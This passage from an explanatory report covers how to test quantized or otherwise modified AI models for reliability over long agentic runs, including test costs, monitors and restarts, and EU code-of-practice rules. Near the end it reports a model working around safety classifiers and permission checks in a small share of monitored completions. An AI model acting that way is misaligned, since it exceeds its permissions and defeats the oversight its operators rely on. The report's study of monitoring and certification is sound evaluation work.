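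Repeated runs show how much of a difference is due to chance, but they can't replace a wide range of tasks. Suppose a tester runs each of 30 tasks ten times, and the correlation between results on the same task is 0.2. The 300 runs then carry about as much information as 107 independent ones, so a record with no failures would support a claim of at least 97% survival instead of 99%. Peng and colleagues recommend resampling whole tasks to calculate uncertainty, which accounts for this correlation.

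### What the test would cost

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists the model at $50 per million output tokens. Customers can't quantize it or steer its activations, and the open models that engineers usually modify tend to be cheaper to run, so this price is only a reference point. The table assumes that the baseline completes 80% of runs and that every run lasts until the horizon.

| Deployment horizon | Tolerated loss | Runs of each version | Tokens written by both | Cost of the output |
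|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36,000 tokens | 10 points | 200 | 14 million | $700 |
| 36,000 tokens | 5 points | 790 | 57 million | $2,800 |
| 1 million tokens | 10 points | 200 | 400 million | $20,000 |
| 1 million tokens | 5 points | 790 | 1.6 billion | $79,000 |

At the same price, the 300 clean runs of a million tokens would cost $15,000. A company about to use a model for thousands of long runs could afford any of these tests.

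Input can cost far more than output. In the very long programming runs of Desai and colleagues, output made up only about 0.5% of the tokens. At that rate, 300 million output tokens would come with about 60 billion input tokens, which would cost around $600,000 at Claude Fable 5's list price of $10 per million, before any discount for repeated text.

A run that writes a million tokens also exceeds the request and context limits described earlier. It has to drop or summarize part of its history, so the test covers the rules for doing so as well as the model.

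### Cheaper tests

Several partial tests cost much less, and each misses something different.

| Test | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Many short runs | Failures with a constant hazard | Damage that builds up or starts later |
| A few full-length runs | Common failures at any position | Rare failures |
| Short continuations of long saved runs | Trouble with a long context or a full cache | Damage from the model's own earlier output |
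| Planted errors | Weaker self-correction | How often errors arise |
| Separate stages from clean checkpoints | Stages that the modified model finds harder | Faults inherited from earlier stages |

Testers can save a long run and start each trial from it, rather than generating it again every time. For example, they could record the baseline's first 90,000 tokens on a task, then have each version of the model write the next 5,000 several times. Anthropic already starts some tests from recorded sessions. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists a test for destructive actions that resamples transcripts from the coding agent Claude Code.

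For some interventions, such as rounding the recurrent state, steering and cache eviction, the tester would have to replay the transcript token by token with the intervention on to recreate the state the model would have reached. If the software instead reads 90,000 tokens in a single pass, a model with a coarsely rounded recurrent state will skip almost all of the rounding that would have happened during generation, as in the tests by Yao and colleagues.

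Testers can use planted errors to estimate a model's hazard, or chance of failure per token, by multiplying its rate of serious slips by the share it fails to recover from. Suppose short runs show that the baseline and the modified model each make a serious slip once every 10,000 tokens. The tester then starts other runs just after a planted slip and finds that the baseline fails to recover in 2% of them and the modified model in 10%. The hazards are then 0.000002 and 0.00001 per token, so 82% of the baseline's 100,000-token runs would avoid failure, compared with 37% of the modified model's. A test without planted errors would need several hundred thousand tokens to see a few failures. The method assumes that planted slips are as hard to recover from as natural ones, and that both the slip rate and the recovery rate stay the same throughout the run.

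Starting each stage of a test from correct work can make a model look much better than it is. Peng and colleagues cite SWE-Milestone, a benchmark in which coding agents develop a program through a series of milestones. Agents scored about 80% or more when they started each milestone from a correct version of the code, but the best score was 38% when they had to build on their own work. Some of this gap could come from ordinary compounding, which the two scores alone can't separate from inherited faults, but the lower score is still the relevant one for deployment.

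### Could monitoring and restarts replace certification?

An engineer might reasonably object that an agent never needs to run for a million tokens without interruption. Software can detect loops, restart a run that goes wrong, and clear the context before damage builds up. If that works, only the short stretches between resets need testing.

The arithmetic partly supports this. If a reset every 10,000 tokens returned each of the three invented models to its starting condition, the share of runs that failed by token 100,000 would fall from 63% to about 10% with the rising hazard, and to zero with the break at token 50,000. With a constant hazard it would stay at 63%, because a fresh start is no safer than continuing. But if a monitor caught 95% of the failures in that case and a restart repaired each one caught, only about 5% of runs would be lost.

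The experiments described earlier suggest that monitoring can work for some failures, such as loops in a 2-bit model and bad passages in the Conrad experiment. In both cases, the monitors detected failures that had already begun. The results from the early-warning probes showed that predicting failures is harder.

Evidence from agents is less favourable. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but an agent acted on it in only 7. A deviation was flagged in 29 runs. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the faulty state. One system could detect loops, but its new plans kept the mistaken belief that caused them, so the loops returned in a different form.

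Restoring the agent's own state to the moment before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. The figure of 35 is itself optimistic, because it assumes that someone knows where the error began, which a checkpoint alone doesn't identify.

Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs. A run that a monitor rescued would have counted as a success and been left out, so we can't tell from the figures how often monitoring works. Most of the errors were bad decisions or invented facts, whereas an intervention on a model may cause more loops and damaged cache entries, which a restart can clear more easily. Still, the results show that existing controls leave many failures uncorrected, and that restarts alone would not have fixed most of those failures.

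The controls that looked most promising check the agent's work against something outside its own reasoning. The annotator thought an independent judge reading the evidence the agent ignored would have addressed the problem in 74% of failed runs, fixed rules about the task's scope in 67%, and checking beliefs against the environment before acting in 43%. Nobody reran the agents with these controls in place, so the true benefits could be much smaller.

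Restarting an agent can't undo some kinds of damage. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that a restored agent can repeat actions it had already completed, including payments. In 92 of their 95 runs, the agent changed nothing in any shared or outside system, so the study provides little evidence of how often this would happen in real use. An agent that sends messages or moves money needs controls that stop a bad action before it happens.

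Resets can also leave part of the problem in place. Replacing old history with a summary did not reliably undo persona drift in the coding sessions described earlier. Clearing the whole history would remove more of the damage, but also facts that the agent needs.

The monitor would also need to be certified. To establish with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of failures, it would have to catch 59 out of 59 in testing. If one full-length run in 100 fails, collecting 59 natural failures takes about 5,900 runs, nearly 20 times as many as certifying the model directly at 99%. Planted failures would require fewer runs, but the monitor might catch them more easily than natural ones.

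Monitoring and resets can therefore shorten the stretches that need the most testing, but the whole system still needs testing too. A sensible compromise is to test the stretches between resets heavily, then run the complete system to its full length at least 30 times. If all 30 runs succeeded, the tester could be 95% confident that at least 90% of full-length runs would succeed.

### What the rules and developers require

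The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, gives providers of the most advanced models one way to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that the code is voluntary and that the Commission's enforcement began on August 2, 2026.

Under the code's standards for rigorous testing, tests should match the model's expected use, for example by giving it equivalent agent software and tools, and results should be a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. The code lists large enough samples and repeated runs under different conditions among the ways to show that a test is sound. The standards don't set a minimum number of tokens, turns or steps, but a provider that expects million-token runs and tests only short ones would struggle to meet their spirit.

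The code is more specific about retesting. A provider must update its report on a model if there are reasonable grounds to think that its earlier safety case no longer holds. Examples include further training after the original release, access to more tools, more computation during use, and a material change in how people use the model. A provider that deliberately makes such a change must complete the full risk assessment before releasing it.

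It is harder to say whether quantizing a model or compressing its cache would trigger the full assessment. Either would if it materially affected the model's capabilities or tendencies, but a short test might miss a material change that appears only in long runs. A provider relying on that test could then skip the full assessment.

A separate rule for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed has a related weakness. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on lightweight capability benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. This is meant to catch models that have become more dangerous by becoming more capable, but a damaged model scores lower and so meets the condition easily. The provider must also know of no difference, including in the model's safeguards, that could materially increase the risk, but the provider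 might not know about a safeguard that fails only late in a conversation.

The code also covers a narrower problem than certification would. It concerns large-scale risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, and it lists unreliable performance only as a possible source of these risks. Its drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations, so they were not writing for a business that quantizes a small open model for its own agents.

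METR (2025) published a sample safety framework that developers could adapt to the code. The framework includes trigger points for lighter and fuller re-evaluation. METR presents it as example language, not necessarily as its view of an ideal framework.

Developers already follow parts of the protocol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights but have different safeguards, names the version used in each test. Unless otherwise stated, the tests used the final model, not an earlier one from training. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores with safeguards switched on unless otherwise noted. This avoids certifying a configuration different from the one released.

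Anthropic also monitors real use inside the company, where it found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That rate is less reassuring for a long run than for a single response. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and responses were independent, about 10% of runs with 1,000 responses would contain at least one such case. The true figure could be much lower, because 0.01% is an upper limit and the cases may cluster in a few runs. Reporting the rate per run as well would show what share of runs are affected.

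Another common shortcut is to compare the model with an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 supports its risk assessment partly by noting that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. That argument is reasonable for risks that grow with capability, but it would be a poor one for a quantized or steered model, where the concern is that the change has damaged something.

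Some developers also allow flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' practices with the code. They do this to find out the most a model can do when given enough tokens. Testers could also record when each failure begins in these long outputs, and so learn from the same runs how long the model stays reliable.
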